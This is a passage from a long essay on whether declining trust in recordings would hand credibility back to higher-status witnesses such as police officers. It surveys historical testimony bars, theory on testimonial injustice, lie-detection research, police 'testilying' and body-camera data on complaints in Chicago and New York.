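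Shapin does not deny that people used these other tests, so he and Shapiro disagree mainly about how much weight people gave to each. Shapiro's point still matters for the credibility shift because it shows that even in an openly ranked society without recordings, people could judge testimony in ways that had little to do with who was speaking. If recordings become less trusted, fact-finders will have those methods too.

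### Race and the right to testify

American racial bars on testimony were much harsher than the other competency rules. The rule against testimony by parties with an interest in a lawsuit applied to both sides, but the racial bars left white witnesses free to testify against anyone.

In slave states, courts would not hear enslaved people's testimony against white people, and most of these states excluded free Black witnesses too. Crain, in *The Fourteenth Amendment Right to Access Criminal Justice* (2026), explains that this did more damage than it would today because a nineteenth-century victim normally started a prosecution by swearing a complaint before a local magistrate, who was then expected to order an arrest. People whose oath did not count against a white man usually could not have him arrested. In 1856 the legal writer George Stroud wrote that a white man could murder his slave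 in front of any number of Black witnesses and go unpunished, provided no other white person was there.

Some slaveholding states recognized the harm of excluding true testimony. In 1799 Delaware's legislature allowed free Black people to testify in criminal cases when no competent white witness had been present. In 1840, three white men were tried there for kidnapping William Clarkson, a free Black boy. Their lawyer argued that Clarkson could not testify because a white accomplice had been present and could give evidence. The judge rejected the argument, reasoning that kidnappers could otherwise silence their victims by bringing more white men along.

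California, a free state, barred Black, mixed-race and Native American people from testifying against white people. In *People v. Hall* (1854), the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of George Hall, a white man who had murdered a Chinese miner, Ling Sing, because Chinese witnesses had testified against him. Chief Justice Hugh Murray reasoned that the existing bar also covered Chinese people, relying partly on a theory about the racial origins of Native Americans. According to *Sitting in Darkness*, a study of Mark Twain's writing on Asia and race, the ruling made Chinese residents a target for violent crime.

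In another California murder case, described in ACLU of Northern California's *The Crime of Testimony Laws*, the judge refused to hear the Black eyewitnesses to a killing by a man named Schell. James Cowes, who also saw the killing, identified himself as white, but the defence disputed this, and the judge ordered an examination of the hair all over Cowes's body. Supposed experts decided he was Black, so the jury never heard him, and Schell received a light sentence.

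These bars ended across the South only as a result of the Civil War. In May 1865 the head of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency responsible for people freed from slavery, ordered its officers to take over disputes wherever local courts refused Black testimony. Southern politicians realised that they could get rid of the Bureau's courts by admitting such testimony, and several legislatures did so, but with tight limits. Crain found that most of the new laws let Black people testify only in cases where a Black person was a party or a victim. Some also required the testimony to be spoken in court. Magistrates normally took written statements in case a witness later died or disappeared, so under this requirement a criminal could destroy the evidence by killing the witness. Congress removed these limits in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to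 "give evidence".

Courts often still disbelieved Black witnesses after the formal bar on their testimony was lifted. Newspapers reported in October 1865 that many Mississippi courts were rejecting Black people's written statements, even though the governor had told them to accept Black testimony. An official quoted in a report on the South that year wrote that Black residents had stopped taking complaints to the local magistrates because they knew from experience that "their oath is a mere farce." Legislators can change who may testify, but they cannot make a magistrate or juror believe a witness, and because juries deliberate in private, as Fisher points out, a juror who refuses to is hard to catch.

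### How photographs got into court

Photography became public in 1839, and some lawyers soon saw it as a witness without human faults. An American law journal said in 1869 that the camera never deliberately falsifies and that its pictures don't fade as memories do. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a murdered man's cut throat. In an opinion quoted by Cabinet magazine, Chief Justice James Jackson could not imagine a more impartial witness than the sun, and asked why "this dumb witness" should not show the jury the truth.

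In 1869 William Mumler, a New York photographer, faced a criminal hearing for fraud over portraits in which a faint figure appeared beside the sitter. He said the figures were spirits. Diamantis and colleagues note that experienced photographers had watched him work without discovering how he did it. At the hearing, photographers explained several ways of making such pictures, including double exposure. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against Mumler and produced a picture of himself with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, which a photographer had made for him as a demonstration. Mumler's side called satisfied customers, including a banker who recognised his dead wife and a former judge of the state's supreme court.

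Nobody could show from the pictures alone how Mumler had made them, so much of the hearing depended on who would vouch for what. The respectable witnesses did not persuade the magistrate, who said he suspected trickery but released Mumler because the prosecution had not proved how the trick worked. An image that nobody could authenticate or disprove helped the side without the burden of proof, which here was the faker. Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, who counts the double exposures of the 1860s among the fakes that courts have already learned to handle.

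Jennifer Mnookin's *The Image of Truth* (1998) traces how American courts gradually came to treat photographs cautiously, like drawings. In *Cowley v. People* (1881), New York's highest court reasoned that a photograph was the same kind of proof as a painter's portrait. Jurors could see a photograph if a witness testified that it was a good likeness, and they remained free to doubt it. In theory, the witness's testimony was the evidence and the photograph only illustrated it.

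The law gave a photograph no weight apart from the word of the witness who vouched for it. This solved the problem of fakes by turning it back into the old problem of lying witnesses. It also meant that, in theory, a photograph could not help someone the jury disbelieved. Diamantis and colleagues doubt that jurors ever thought this way. A juror who sees a detailed photograph of an injury will probably believe the details, even if the witness mentioned none of them. If so, photographs helped distrusted witnesses in practice, despite the rule.

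No witness could confirm the accuracy of a picture of something nobody had seen, such as the bones in an X-ray. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), a bank's camera had started only after the robbers locked the staff in the vault, so no employee could testify that the film was accurate. The court admitted it because other witnesses explained how the camera worked and what had happened to the film afterwards. Under this "silent witness" theory, jurors can treat a recording as evidence in its own right if someone shows that a reliable process produced it.

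The change made recordings less dependent on eyewitnesses, but somebody still has to testify about the camera. A bank has staff who can do this routinely, while a person who finds a damaging clip online may know nothing about how it was made. But someone who films an event herself can still use the older method and testify that the video matches what she saw. If the judge lets the jurors watch it, they can believe the video more than they would have believed her.

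### How good is the analogy?

This history strongly supports one step in the argument, that people with only testimony to go on often weigh it by status. They did so in different centuries and legal systems, in both law and science. They also used other tests throughout, so the history does not show that status usually decided the result.

History gives little support to the idea that recordings ended the rules barring certain people from testifying. Reformers and, in the South, the federal army ended the formal rules. Parliament let most witnesses with a stake in a case testify in 1843, when photography was four years old and could not capture a fight. Congress acted against racial bars on testimony in 1866. By then many people had sat for a portrait, but portable sound recorders did not reach investigators until the 1950s, and ordinary people could not film an arrest until later still.

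Recordings did not end the old rules that barred people such as the poor and atheists from testifying, so doubt about recordings gives legislators no new reason to restore them. The United States also has constitutional guarantees of equal treatment that it did not have in 1854. Informal disbelief, which never needed a rule, could still return.

The best comparison is therefore with the period from about 1870 to 1950, when nearly everyone was allowed to testify, hardly anyone could record an event as it happened, and jurors were free to believe whom they liked. People with little status did badly in that period, as a trial from just after it shows. In 1955 Mose Wright, a Black farmworker in Mississippi, went to court and identified the two white men who had taken his great-nephew Emmett Till from his house before murdering the boy. No law kept Wright from testifying, but an all-white jury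 acquitted both men in about an hour. A few months later they admitted the killing to a magazine.

Disbelief may not explain the acquittal. A researcher who interviewed jurors some years later reported that they had not doubted the men's guilt. If that is right, Wright's credibility was not the problem, and a video of the kidnapping might not have changed the verdict. Some of what looks like a shortage of evidence in the years before cameras was unwillingness to act on evidence, and doubt about recordings could not by itself bring that unwillingness back. The makeup of juries has also changed since 1955, for reasons that had little to do with cameras.

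## Does a speaker's status still affect who is believed?

Nearly anyone may now testify in court, and no modern handbook tells judges to prefer a rich witness to a poor one. The third link in the argument requires only that fact-finders with little else to go on still informally favour speakers of higher status. Philosophers have a theory about why they might, and psychologists and lawyers have evidence that they do, though that evidence is much stronger for some kinds of speakers than for others.

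### Testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) notes that listeners must judge how far to trust speakers they often know little about, so they rely on stereotypes. She thinks this can be entirely proper, as when a listener assumes that a doctor knows about medicine. But when the stereotype is a prejudice, the listener believes the speaker less than the evidence warrants, which Fricker calls a credibility deficit. This wrongs the speaker as someone capable of knowing things.

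Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man in 1930s Alabama, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and that a childhood accident had disabled Robinson's left arm. Robinson then explains that he did odd jobs for Mayella because he felt sorry for her. Local custom does not let a Black man pity a white woman, so this turns the all-white jury against him, and they convict. Fricker insists that the jurors really think he is guilty. The men who acquitted Emmett Till's killers, by contrast, did not believe their own verdict, if the researcher who later interviewed them was right.

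Robinson's strong physical evidence did not save him, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a good recording protects people from prejudice. But Fricker thinks only a strong prejudice in an unusual setting makes people reject something plainly believable. More often, prejudice subtly raises or lowers a speaker's credibility, sometimes by enough to change whether the speaker is believed. The officer's status had this effect in the bruised man's case.

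Fricker does not count a mistaken judgment of credibility as an injustice if it involves no prejudice. In one of her examples, an ethicist looks up a man online, wrongly concludes that he is a medic and discounts his opinion on moral philosophy. Fricker sees no injustice here, even if the search was careless. The distinction matters for blame, but it matters less to a complainant, who gets less credibility than they deserve either way.

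### Can someone else's credibility hurt you?

Prejudice can also make listeners believe a speaker too much. Fricker calls this a credibility excess and says it is not normally an injustice, because it does not insult the person who receives it. She makes one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom people have flattered since childhood until he can no longer take criticism. She also thinks that an excess does not normally take credibility away from other people, since credibility isn't a limited good like wealth.

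José Medina (2011), in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*, treats excess credibility as undeserved privilege. He sees credibility judgements as comparative, so treating some people as unusually trustworthy implicitly treats others as less so. David Coady thinks that credibility is often scarce and that people compete for it.

In *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2020) explains when credibility becomes scarce. Two people can disagree about whether a restaurant is open without either losing credibility, because one may simply be mistaken. But if someone confesses to a murder and then retracts the confession, an innocent mistake cannot explain the difference, so believing one statement means disbelieving the other.

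An officer who says a man fell and a man who says the officer punched him are in nearly the same position. Without a video, giving the officer's denial double weight lowered the estimated chance of a punch to 33%. A fact-finder who weighs the denial fairly but ignores the complaint reaches the same figure. Fricker may be right about who has been insulted, but a complainant can lose because the officer is believed too much, even if everyone gives the complainant's own word the weight it deserves. A study designed to detect only prejudice against complainants would miss this.

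Gonzales Rose makes a similar argument about criminal trials in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*. She wants courts to consider the excess credibility given to prosecution witnesses together with the credibility deficit that minority defendants face. In *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, Picinali (2025) replies that the two need not always go together and asks when they do.

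Giving some speakers too much credibility can harm others even when nobody is competing to be believed. Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, simulated a community of researchers who choose between two treatments, share their results and update their beliefs. Every researcher reports results correctly 85% of the time. Members of a dominant group treat one another's reports as more reliable than that, in some runs as perfectly reliable, but judge everyone else's accurately. Across 100,000 runs for each combination of settings, this overrating made the whole community settle on the better treatment less often. When the community did succeed, it did so faster, and the dominant group got most of the benefit of that speed. The simulation is not evidence about real people, but it shows how a group can fall behind without anyone underrating its members.

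### Suspects and women who report rape

Rank alone does not explain who is believed, because courts sometimes believe false confessions from low-status suspects. When Lackey wrote, DNA tests had cleared 367 people convicted by American courts, and 28% of those cases involved false confessions. One was the case of Juan Rivera, a former special-education student in Illinois who was 19 when detectives questioned him for four days about the rape and murder of an 11-year-old girl. He signed two confessions, the first so full of errors that the prosecutor sent investigators back for another. Three juries convicted him, the last after DNA tests had excluded him as the source of semen found in the girl's body. Prosecutors argued that she had earlier had sex with someone else. Rivera spent 19 years in prison.

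Rivera had very little status, but jurors believed him the one time he said what the police wanted to hear, and his denials had almost no effect. Lackey calls this agential testimonial injustice, in which listeners give too much credibility to a statement that someone obtained by overriding the speaker's own judgement, for example through deception or exhaustion. As in the older English practice of favouring sworn accusers, the speaker's position in the case matters more than his position in society. An institution can therefore benefit from the testimony of powerless people as well as from its own.

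Lackey also argues that Fricker's idea of social identity is too narrow. People can give a speaker too much credence because of their occupation, as when hospital staff believe doctors over nurses on questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Labels such as "suspect" or "prisoner" can make people less likely to believe a speaker. Lackey's version of the theory therefore applies more naturally to police officers and the people they arrest than a version limited to race or gender.

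Women who report sexual violence face the best-documented credibility deficit in modern law. *Incredible Women* (Tuerkheimer, 2017) defines "credibility discounting" as an unwarranted failure to believe someone because of prejudice. American rape law once built this discount into its rules by requiring corroboration and a prompt complaint, and by having judges caution jurors about accusers. Legislators and courts have since dropped many of these rules. Tuerkheimer argues that police and prosecutors now apply the same discount informally, partly because they greatly overestimate how often women make false reports.

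Tuerkheimer separates two questions that listeners tend to confuse: whether the speaker is trustworthy and whether her story is plausible. Listeners can doubt a complainant on both counts, since those with wrong ideas about how rape victims behave will find a true account implausible. Distrust then reinforces itself, because a suspicious listener, as described by the philosopher Karen Jones, on whom Tuerkheimer draws, looks for inconsistencies, exaggerates the ones he finds and overlooks innocent explanations for them.

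Tuerkheimer points out that sexual assault cases often have corroboration, such as text messages, medical reports or people who saw the victim soon afterwards, contrary to the common view that they are just one person's word against another's. But police judge the complainant before they investigate, and if they disbelieve her they may never collect any of it. Fact-finders also tend to interpret corroboration according to what they already think of her. Recordings could be discounted in the same way. If people can plausibly doubt any file, a listener who distrusts a woman has a ready reason to distrust her video too, so the video can no longer correct his opinion of her.

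*Doubting Domestic Violence Survivors' Credibility and Dismissing Their Experiences* (2019) extends the argument to women who report abuse by their partners. According to a review, Lackey's later book, *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, gives the example of listeners who discount women who report a sexual assault but readily believe the same women if they withdraw the report.

The discount is not uniform, however. Tilton points out in *Rape Myths, Catastrophe, and Credibility* that claims that Black men raped white women have often been taken extremely seriously. Mayella Ewell was poor and female, and the jury believed her. Multiple accusers can also overcome the discount, but it may take many of them. Lackey notes that the first few women and girls who accused Larry Nassar, a sports doctor, persuaded few people, and that the public came to believe the accusers as their number rose past 300.

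### What the theory can and cannot predict

If people trust recordings less, the theory predicts that those who already suffer a credibility deficit will lose the most, especially in close cases. It also implies a loss for people depicted in fakes. A woman shown in a fabricated video can do little to counter it except deny it, and her denial will work better if people already trust her. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) argue that forcing someone to issue such a denial wrongs them even when everyone believes the denial.

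The theory does not predict how large these losses will be, and it cannot be used to identify individual cases with much confidence. The Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project's *Testimonial Injustice* (2024) lists three facts that someone would have to establish: that the listener has a prejudice, which may conflict with her stated beliefs; that the speaker received less credibility than he deserved; and that the prejudice was the cause. Jurors deliberate in private, so usually nobody can establish any of them. The theory also does not predict which prejudice will have the most influence when several apply, or whether a listener will ignore status and compare how detailed the two accounts are, so experiments are needed to answer those questions.

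### How well do people spot lies?

Status would matter less if people could tell who was lying. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

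By these figures, listeners judge 61% of true statements and 53% of lies to be honest, so an impression of honesty is only 1.15 times as likely when the speaker is telling the truth as when he is lying. A listener who was 50% confident that a speaker was truthful should become about 54% confident after forming that impression. In the bruised man's case, deference to the officer halved the odds, a far bigger effect than the accuracy of listeners' impressions could justify. The participants in these studies mostly judged short statements, often with little at stake for the speaker, and a jury also hears cross-examination and other evidence. Still, how sincere a witness looks to jurors is very weak evidence of whether the witness is telling the truth.

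Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. A later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, found that experienced judges of deception did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than luck would produce among so many people. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found almost no correlation (0.04) between people's confidence in their judgments and their accuracy.

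Listeners rely on poor cues to deception. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, found that people's judgements of deception correlated most strongly (0.59) with an impression that the speaker was incompetent. This correlation is probably the best reason to expect status to affect who is believed. A witness may seem incompetent because they are nervous, badly educated or unused to official settings, and a police officer who testifies every month is unlikely to be any of these.

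### How a witness sounds and who she is

In the 1970s the anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues recorded criminal trials in North Carolina. Some witnesses hedged a lot ("sort of", "I think"), hesitated, and made statements sound like questions, a style the researchers called powerless speech. O'Barr and Bowman Atkins argued in 1980 that this style was tied more closely to status than to sex, since women who testified as experts used it little and low-status men used it a lot.

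Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978), in *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, gave students the same evidence in either a powerful or a powerless speech style, and the witness who spoke in the powerful style generally came across as more credible. So status can influence listeners through speech style even if they don't know the witness's rank and would never consciously prefer a rich witness. Confidence has a similar effect. Whitley and Greenberg (1986), in *Role of Eyewitness Confidence in Juror Perceptions of Credibility*, found that it was an important factor in how credible mock jurors found a witness.

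The evidence on race is mixed. UIC Today's *Jurors respond negatively to police overreactions to Black Americans* describes an experiment on an arrest in which an officer used a taser. Mock jurors believed the defendant more when the eyewitness who supported him was white than when the eyewitness was Black. But in a 2003 experiment by Abshire and Bornstein, white mock jurors found a white and a Black eyewitness about equally credible, while Black mock jurors found the Black eyewitness more credible.

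Effects of a defendant's race also tend to be small. Mitchell, Haw and colleagues combined 34 mock-jury studies in 2005 and found that jurors were slightly harsher on defendants of another race, by about 0.09 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. An effect of 0.09 would rarely decide a case, though participants in experiments may guess the study's purpose and show less bias than real jurors do.

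### Police officers as witnesses

Police officers are the most important case for this argument, because they regularly contradict people with less standing, both as accusers and as the accused. American judges commonly tell jurors to weigh an officer's testimony as they would anyone else's, but it is hard to say whether jurors comply. Lynch and Shaw (2023), in *Downstream Effects of Frayed Relations*, note that few researchers have directly studied how laypeople assess officers as witnesses. They cite work on real juries in which people who trusted the police more, or who thought better of the police testimony in the case, were more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot. *Can You Be a Fair and Impartial Juror?* (2015), a student thesis at Tufts University, summarises earlier research as showing that jurors find officers highly credible, although officers are often just as fallible as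 civilians.

An officer's account can shape how people understand a video they have seen. Jones et al. (2017) ran two experiments in which people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing false details, or did both. Even people who had seen the footage reached conclusions that fitted the false details, and their attitudes towards the police predicted how they interpreted it. Part of this effect may not come from deference, since misleading information from almost anyone can distort a witness's memory. But police usually write the first official account, as they did in the Floyd case.

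The taser experiment gives more direct evidence about what happens without a recording. Mock jurors who watched a video of the arrest rated the officer less credible, and were less likely to find the defendant guilty of resisting arrest, than those who read a transcript or did not know that a video existed. But suspecting that a video is fake differs from never seeing it, because jurors may still be influenced by what they saw.

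Judges may defer to officers more than jurors do. Anna Lvovsky argues in *The Judicial Presumption of Police Expertise* (2017) that American judges began treating officers as experts only in the middle of the twentieth century. Police chiefs were then promoting policing as a profession, and judges were hearing officers testify as experts on crimes such as drug dealing and illegal gambling. Judges also came to treat officers as experts when ruling on whether an officer had good reason to stop or search someone. In *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to give due weight to the inferences local officers draw from what they see.

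Lvovsky writes about deference to police officers' expertise, which is different from belief in their accounts of what happened. A judge could accept that an officer knows what a drug deal looks like but doubt that he saw one. In practice the two are hard to separate. If an officer says that a movement looked suspicious to his trained eye, a civilian who was there can hardly contradict him.

### When officers lie

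The best-known evidence that courts accept false police testimony comes from a change in the law in 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Mapp v. Ohio* that state courts must exclude evidence from illegal police searches. Before the ruling, a New York officer could admit that he had searched a man for no good reason and found drugs in his pocket, and the court would still convict, but afterward the same admission would lose the case.

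After *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence, officers began to testify that suspects had dropped drugs on the ground as they approached, which made the seizure legal. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. A 1968 study by Columbia University law students compared narcotics cases from before and after the ruling and found that such accounts had become much more common, while reports of drugs hidden on the suspect had fallen. Irving Younger, a New York judge and former prosecutor, wrote in *People v. McMurty* (1970) that one such story would be unremarkable, but that officers were telling it in hundreds or perhaps thousands of cases a year.

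Some of the change may have been honest, since police may have searched fewer people illegally once they could no longer use the evidence in court. Cases where someone really had dropped the drugs would then make up a larger share of the total. But suspects had, if anything, less reason to throw drugs away after *Mapp*, because a court might now exclude whatever an officer found in their pockets. The most likely explanation is that many officers changed their stories to fit the new rule.

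New York's courts knew about the problem and did little. In *People v. Berrios* (1971), defendants asked the state's highest court to make prosecutors in dropsy cases prove that the search was legal. Manhattan's district attorney supported them, but the court refused. So if a judge found the defendant and the officer equally believable, the defendant would still lose, as the bruised man would without his video.

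The problem continued after the 1970s. When Myron Orfield interviewed judges, prosecutors and public defenders in Chicago around 1990, their estimates of how often officers lied at hearings about the legality of a search ranged from roughly 20% to 50%. In 1994 a commission on corruption in New York's police force reported that officers called the practice "testilying". These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has a reliable count because most successful lies stay hidden. Even the low estimate is striking, since some of the people giving it were judges who ruled on such testimony.

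This evidence suggests that judges sometimes accept police testimony they doubt. A judge who does so may be reluctant to free someone who plainly had drugs, or to call a colleague in the justice system a liar. The credibility shift can therefore help the police even if judges don't think highly of them.

### Not everyone defers to the police

Lynch and Shaw provide the most detailed contrary evidence. They presented 649 American adults who were eligible for jury service, 421 white and 228 Black, with an abbreviated trial of a Black man accused of conspiring to sell cocaine. The main prosecution witnesses were an FBI agent and an informant. On a seven-point scale, Black participants rated the agent's credibility 5.02 on average and white participants 5.64, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. Black participants were also less likely to convict: 65% did so, compared with 76% of white participants.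 Black women, who rated the agent 4.90 on average, accounted for most of the difference.

After Lynch and Shaw accounted for participants' views of the police, participants' race no longer predicted the verdict. This suggests that the racial difference in verdicts came from those views, which earlier research links to people's own experience and that of their friends and families. However, the researchers measured the views after the verdict, so the trial may have influenced them slightly. Three-quarters of the participants were women, and all participants read most of the trial on slides and never deliberated.

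Still, even the most sceptical group rated the agent above the midpoint of the scale, and almost two-thirds of Black participants convicted. It is unclear how much of this was due to her status as an agent, since the case also included text messages and marked cash. Lynch and Shaw also varied whether the informant admitted he hoped for a lighter sentence in return for testifying. The conviction rate was 72.2% when he did and 72.1% when he didn't, apparently because most people assumed he would benefit anyway.

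In an earlier experiment by the same team, mock jurors of all races found the police witnesses less credible when the defendant was Black than when he was white. Some fact-finders thus seem to correct for the bias they expect from the police, the opposite of what a simple theory of status would predict.

General trust in the police is lower than it used to be, and it differs by race and party. In Gallup's annual poll, 48% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police in 2020, the first time the figure had fallen below half. It was 43% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. In 2020, the figure was 56% among white adults and 19% among Black adults, and 82% among Republicans and 28% among Democrats.

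Scandals do not always change these views for long. Lynch and Shaw cite a national panel survey in which favourable opinion of the police fell by 0.27 standard deviations after George Floyd's murder, but the effect disappeared among white respondents within 100 days. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014, a survey of the surrounding county found a significant decline only among Black residents.

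Trust in the federal government is lower still and depends on which party holds the presidency. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 17% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, one of the lowest figures since pollsters first asked in 1958. In 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted it that much. In 2025, under President Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. A government spokesman who denies what a video shows is therefore more likely to be believed by his own party than by the other, whatever his rank.

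Polls may exaggerate how much the people who decide cases distrust the police. Poll questions are about the police in general, while a juror compares a particular officer with a particular defendant, whom she may trust even less. Juries are also not a random sample of the public, because lawyers and judges can remove people who say they would struggle to believe an officer. Lynch and Shaw warn that this excludes Black jurors disproportionately and can leave juries with too many people who trust the police blindly. Police and prosecutors decide which complaints go forward, and they have usually worked with the officers concerned.

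### How strong is the link?

There is good evidence that listeners who cannot tell truth from lies rely on their impressions of the speaker, and that these depend partly on the speaker's status. The evidence that these impressions reliably favour officials is weaker, because few experiments have compared an officer's word with a civilian's in an otherwise identical case, and because trust in officials varies so much between listeners.

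Status has the most effect on who is believed when a few insiders make the decision, such as a detective considering whether to pursue a rape complaint or a judge ruling on whether a search was legal. It also has a strong effect on suspects, prisoners and people with criminal records, whom many kinds of listeners distrust. It helps a police officer moderately before a mostly white jury, but only a little before jurors who have had bad experiences with the police. It barely affects whether the public believes politicians and governments, because that depends mostly on party loyalty.

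## What changed when police encounters began to be recorded?

Complaints against police officers are a good place to look for the effects of recordings because officer and complainant often contradict each other, and an investigator has to decide between them. Many forces also went from filming almost no police encounters to filming most of them within a few years. By 2016, nearly half of American police agencies, and 80% of those with at least 500 officers, had adopted body-worn cameras, as Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues note in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025). The force normally keeps the footage.

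If footage led investigators to rely less on officers' accounts, doubt about footage might lead them to rely on those accounts more again. The comparison is imperfect because cameras also changed how officers work and what people expect to see, and those changes could last even if people stop trusting the footage.

### Complaints in Chicago

Between 2000 and mid-2015, before Chicago's police officers wore cameras, civilians made 111,698 complaints against them, and investigators upheld 2.1%. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021) measured how cameras changed the outcomes of complaints. The city equipped its 22 police districts at different times between June 2016 and December 2017, so the researchers could compare districts that had just received cameras with those still waiting. They studied 2,117 complaints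 from 2013 to 2020 that had reached a finding.

Investigators could uphold a complaint, reject it as false, find that the officer had done what was described but broken no rule, or leave it unresolved for lack of evidence. Cameras raised the share of complaints upheld by 9.9 percentage points, a large change from the 15.4% upheld without them. The share left unresolved also fell, but in the simplest version of the analysis that fall could have been due to chance. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, they found no effect in the first three months, perhaps because some early complaints concerned incidents from before the cameras arrived, but a significant fall in most later periods. The journal version, *The Effect of Body-Worn Cameras on the Adjudication of Citizen Complaints* (2023), also reports a significant fall.

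The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers knew whether a district had cameras but not whether a camera had recorded the incident, so they may have underestimated the effect of footage when it exists. However, the city also replaced its complaints agency in 2017, midway through the rollout. Comparing districts should remove the effect of a citywide change like that, but after December 2017 every district had cameras, so none was left for comparison.

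Results differed by the complainant's race:

| Complainant | Unresolved before cameras | Unresolved after | Upheld before cameras | Upheld after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 53% | 18% | 10% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 50% | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| White | 38% | 16% | 21% | 45% |

The racial gap in unresolved cases almost closed, and Çubukçu and colleagues conclude that cameras help to make the complaints process fairer. But the gaps in upheld complaints widened. Black complainants' success rate tripled, yet their gap with white complainants grew from 11 to 14 percentage points, and the gap for Hispanic complainants grew from 7 to 18. Most of the white complainants' cases that would once have gone unresolved seem to have become findings against the officer, while many of those from other complainants became findings in the officer's favour.

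These are raw percentages. After adjusting for the age, sex and race of complainants and officers, the researchers found no significant difference in how much cameras raised each group's chance of winning. They did not adjust for the kind of complaint, except for police shootings, so some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the complaints themselves. Either way, footage led investigators to reach a conclusion much more often on complaints from Black and Hispanic people, but those complainants were still less likely to win than white ones.

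Many complaints against police were never investigated, so no one weighed a video against an officer's word. Chicago required complainants to visit the agency handling their complaint and sign a sworn statement. Between 2012 and 2020, about 32% of them did not, which usually ended the case.

### Complaints in New York

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), a city agency whose civilian staff investigate complaints against the police, has figures that are more detailed than Chicago's but lack their careful design. Between May 2017 and June 2019, the CCRB upheld 31% of the complaints it fully investigated where it had body-camera footage and 13% where it had no video. It found that the officer had acted within the rules in 30% of cases with footage and 20% of those without. It could not determine what had happened in 23% of cases with footage and 51% of those without video (CCRB,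 2020).

Cases with footage may differ from cases without it in other ways, but a comparison over time gives almost the same result. According to the City of New York, the board left 52% of full investigations undetermined in the ten years before cameras, compared with 22% in 2024.

Footage helped both complainants and officers. The board reached a firm conclusion in 39 of every hundred full investigations without video, and in 76 of every hundred with body-camera footage. Of the 37 extra conclusions, 18 went against the officer and 19 cleared him, either because he had done nothing wrong or because the event had not happened. An officer facing a false complaint therefore has almost as much reason as an honest complainant to want people to trust footage.

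Without video, the board usually said it couldn't tell what had happened. So complainants mostly lost without the board saying it believed the officer, as the man with the bruised face did when the fact-finder ended at 50%. Such results may still hide deference. An investigator who would have accepted a bank manager's account might find the same account insufficient from a teenager with a criminal record, and both decisions would look neutral on paper. The racial gap in Chicago's unresolved cases before cameras is some evidence that this happens.

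Footage made the most difference to complaints about what an officer said, since words leave no physical injury as evidence. With footage, the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) upheld 56% of allegations of discourtesy, compared with 19% without it, and 37% of allegations of offensive language, compared with 15%. The CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* explains that, without video and sound, the board often cannot choose between the complainant's account and the officer's.

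Two cases that the board closed in June 2026 show the difference recordings can make. A man collecting his belongings at a police station complained that an officer with no camera running had called him a "loser". The officer did not recall seeing him, there were no independent witnesses, and the board could not determine what had happened. Another man complained that an officer had choked him with both hands as she put him in a holding cell. The station's cameras showed him miming the choking with his own hands round his neck. They showed no officer touching his neck, and the board cleared her.

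The CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) also reports a larger gap for June 2026, when the board upheld 40% of cases with video and 0% of cases without. But the board upheld 51 of 127 full investigations that month, so both percentages can be right only if one or two of the 127 lacked video. In 2025 the board obtained body-camera footage in 93% of full investigations. The cases without video are now too few, and probably too unusual, to show how investigators would treat an ordinary complaint if they stopped trusting footage.

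Jurors may respond to footage much as investigators do, to judge by the mock jurors in the taser experiment.

### Did officers behave differently?

Cameras might also have stopped some of these disputes from arising. The first randomised trial, in the small Californian city of Rialto, suggested a large effect. Use of force roughly halved in 2012 and complaints fell by about 90%, and the fall in complaints lasted for three years. But when researchers in Washington, DC randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear cameras or not, they found no significant difference in force or complaints. A trial in Las Vegas did find fewer complaints and fewer reports of force among officers with cameras.

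In *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on Officer and Citizen Behaviors*, the criminologist Cynthia Lum reviews 30 studies and reports no clear or consistent effect on use of force. According to the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras*, 26 of those studies examined force, so a shortage of research is unlikely to explain the result. Complaints fell, but Lum says the reason isn't clear. Officers may have behaved better, or people may have become less willing to complain, including people whose complaints would have been false.

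Jefferys and colleagues pooled 18 American studies, ten on cameras and the rest on training and other reforms. Officers covered by a reform used force 11% less often and received 18% fewer complaints, but neither result was statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 25% fall in force to a 5% rise. The only clear fall, of about 31% across force and complaints together, came from two camera trials in which officers had volunteered, and volunteers are probably more willing to switch their cameras on.

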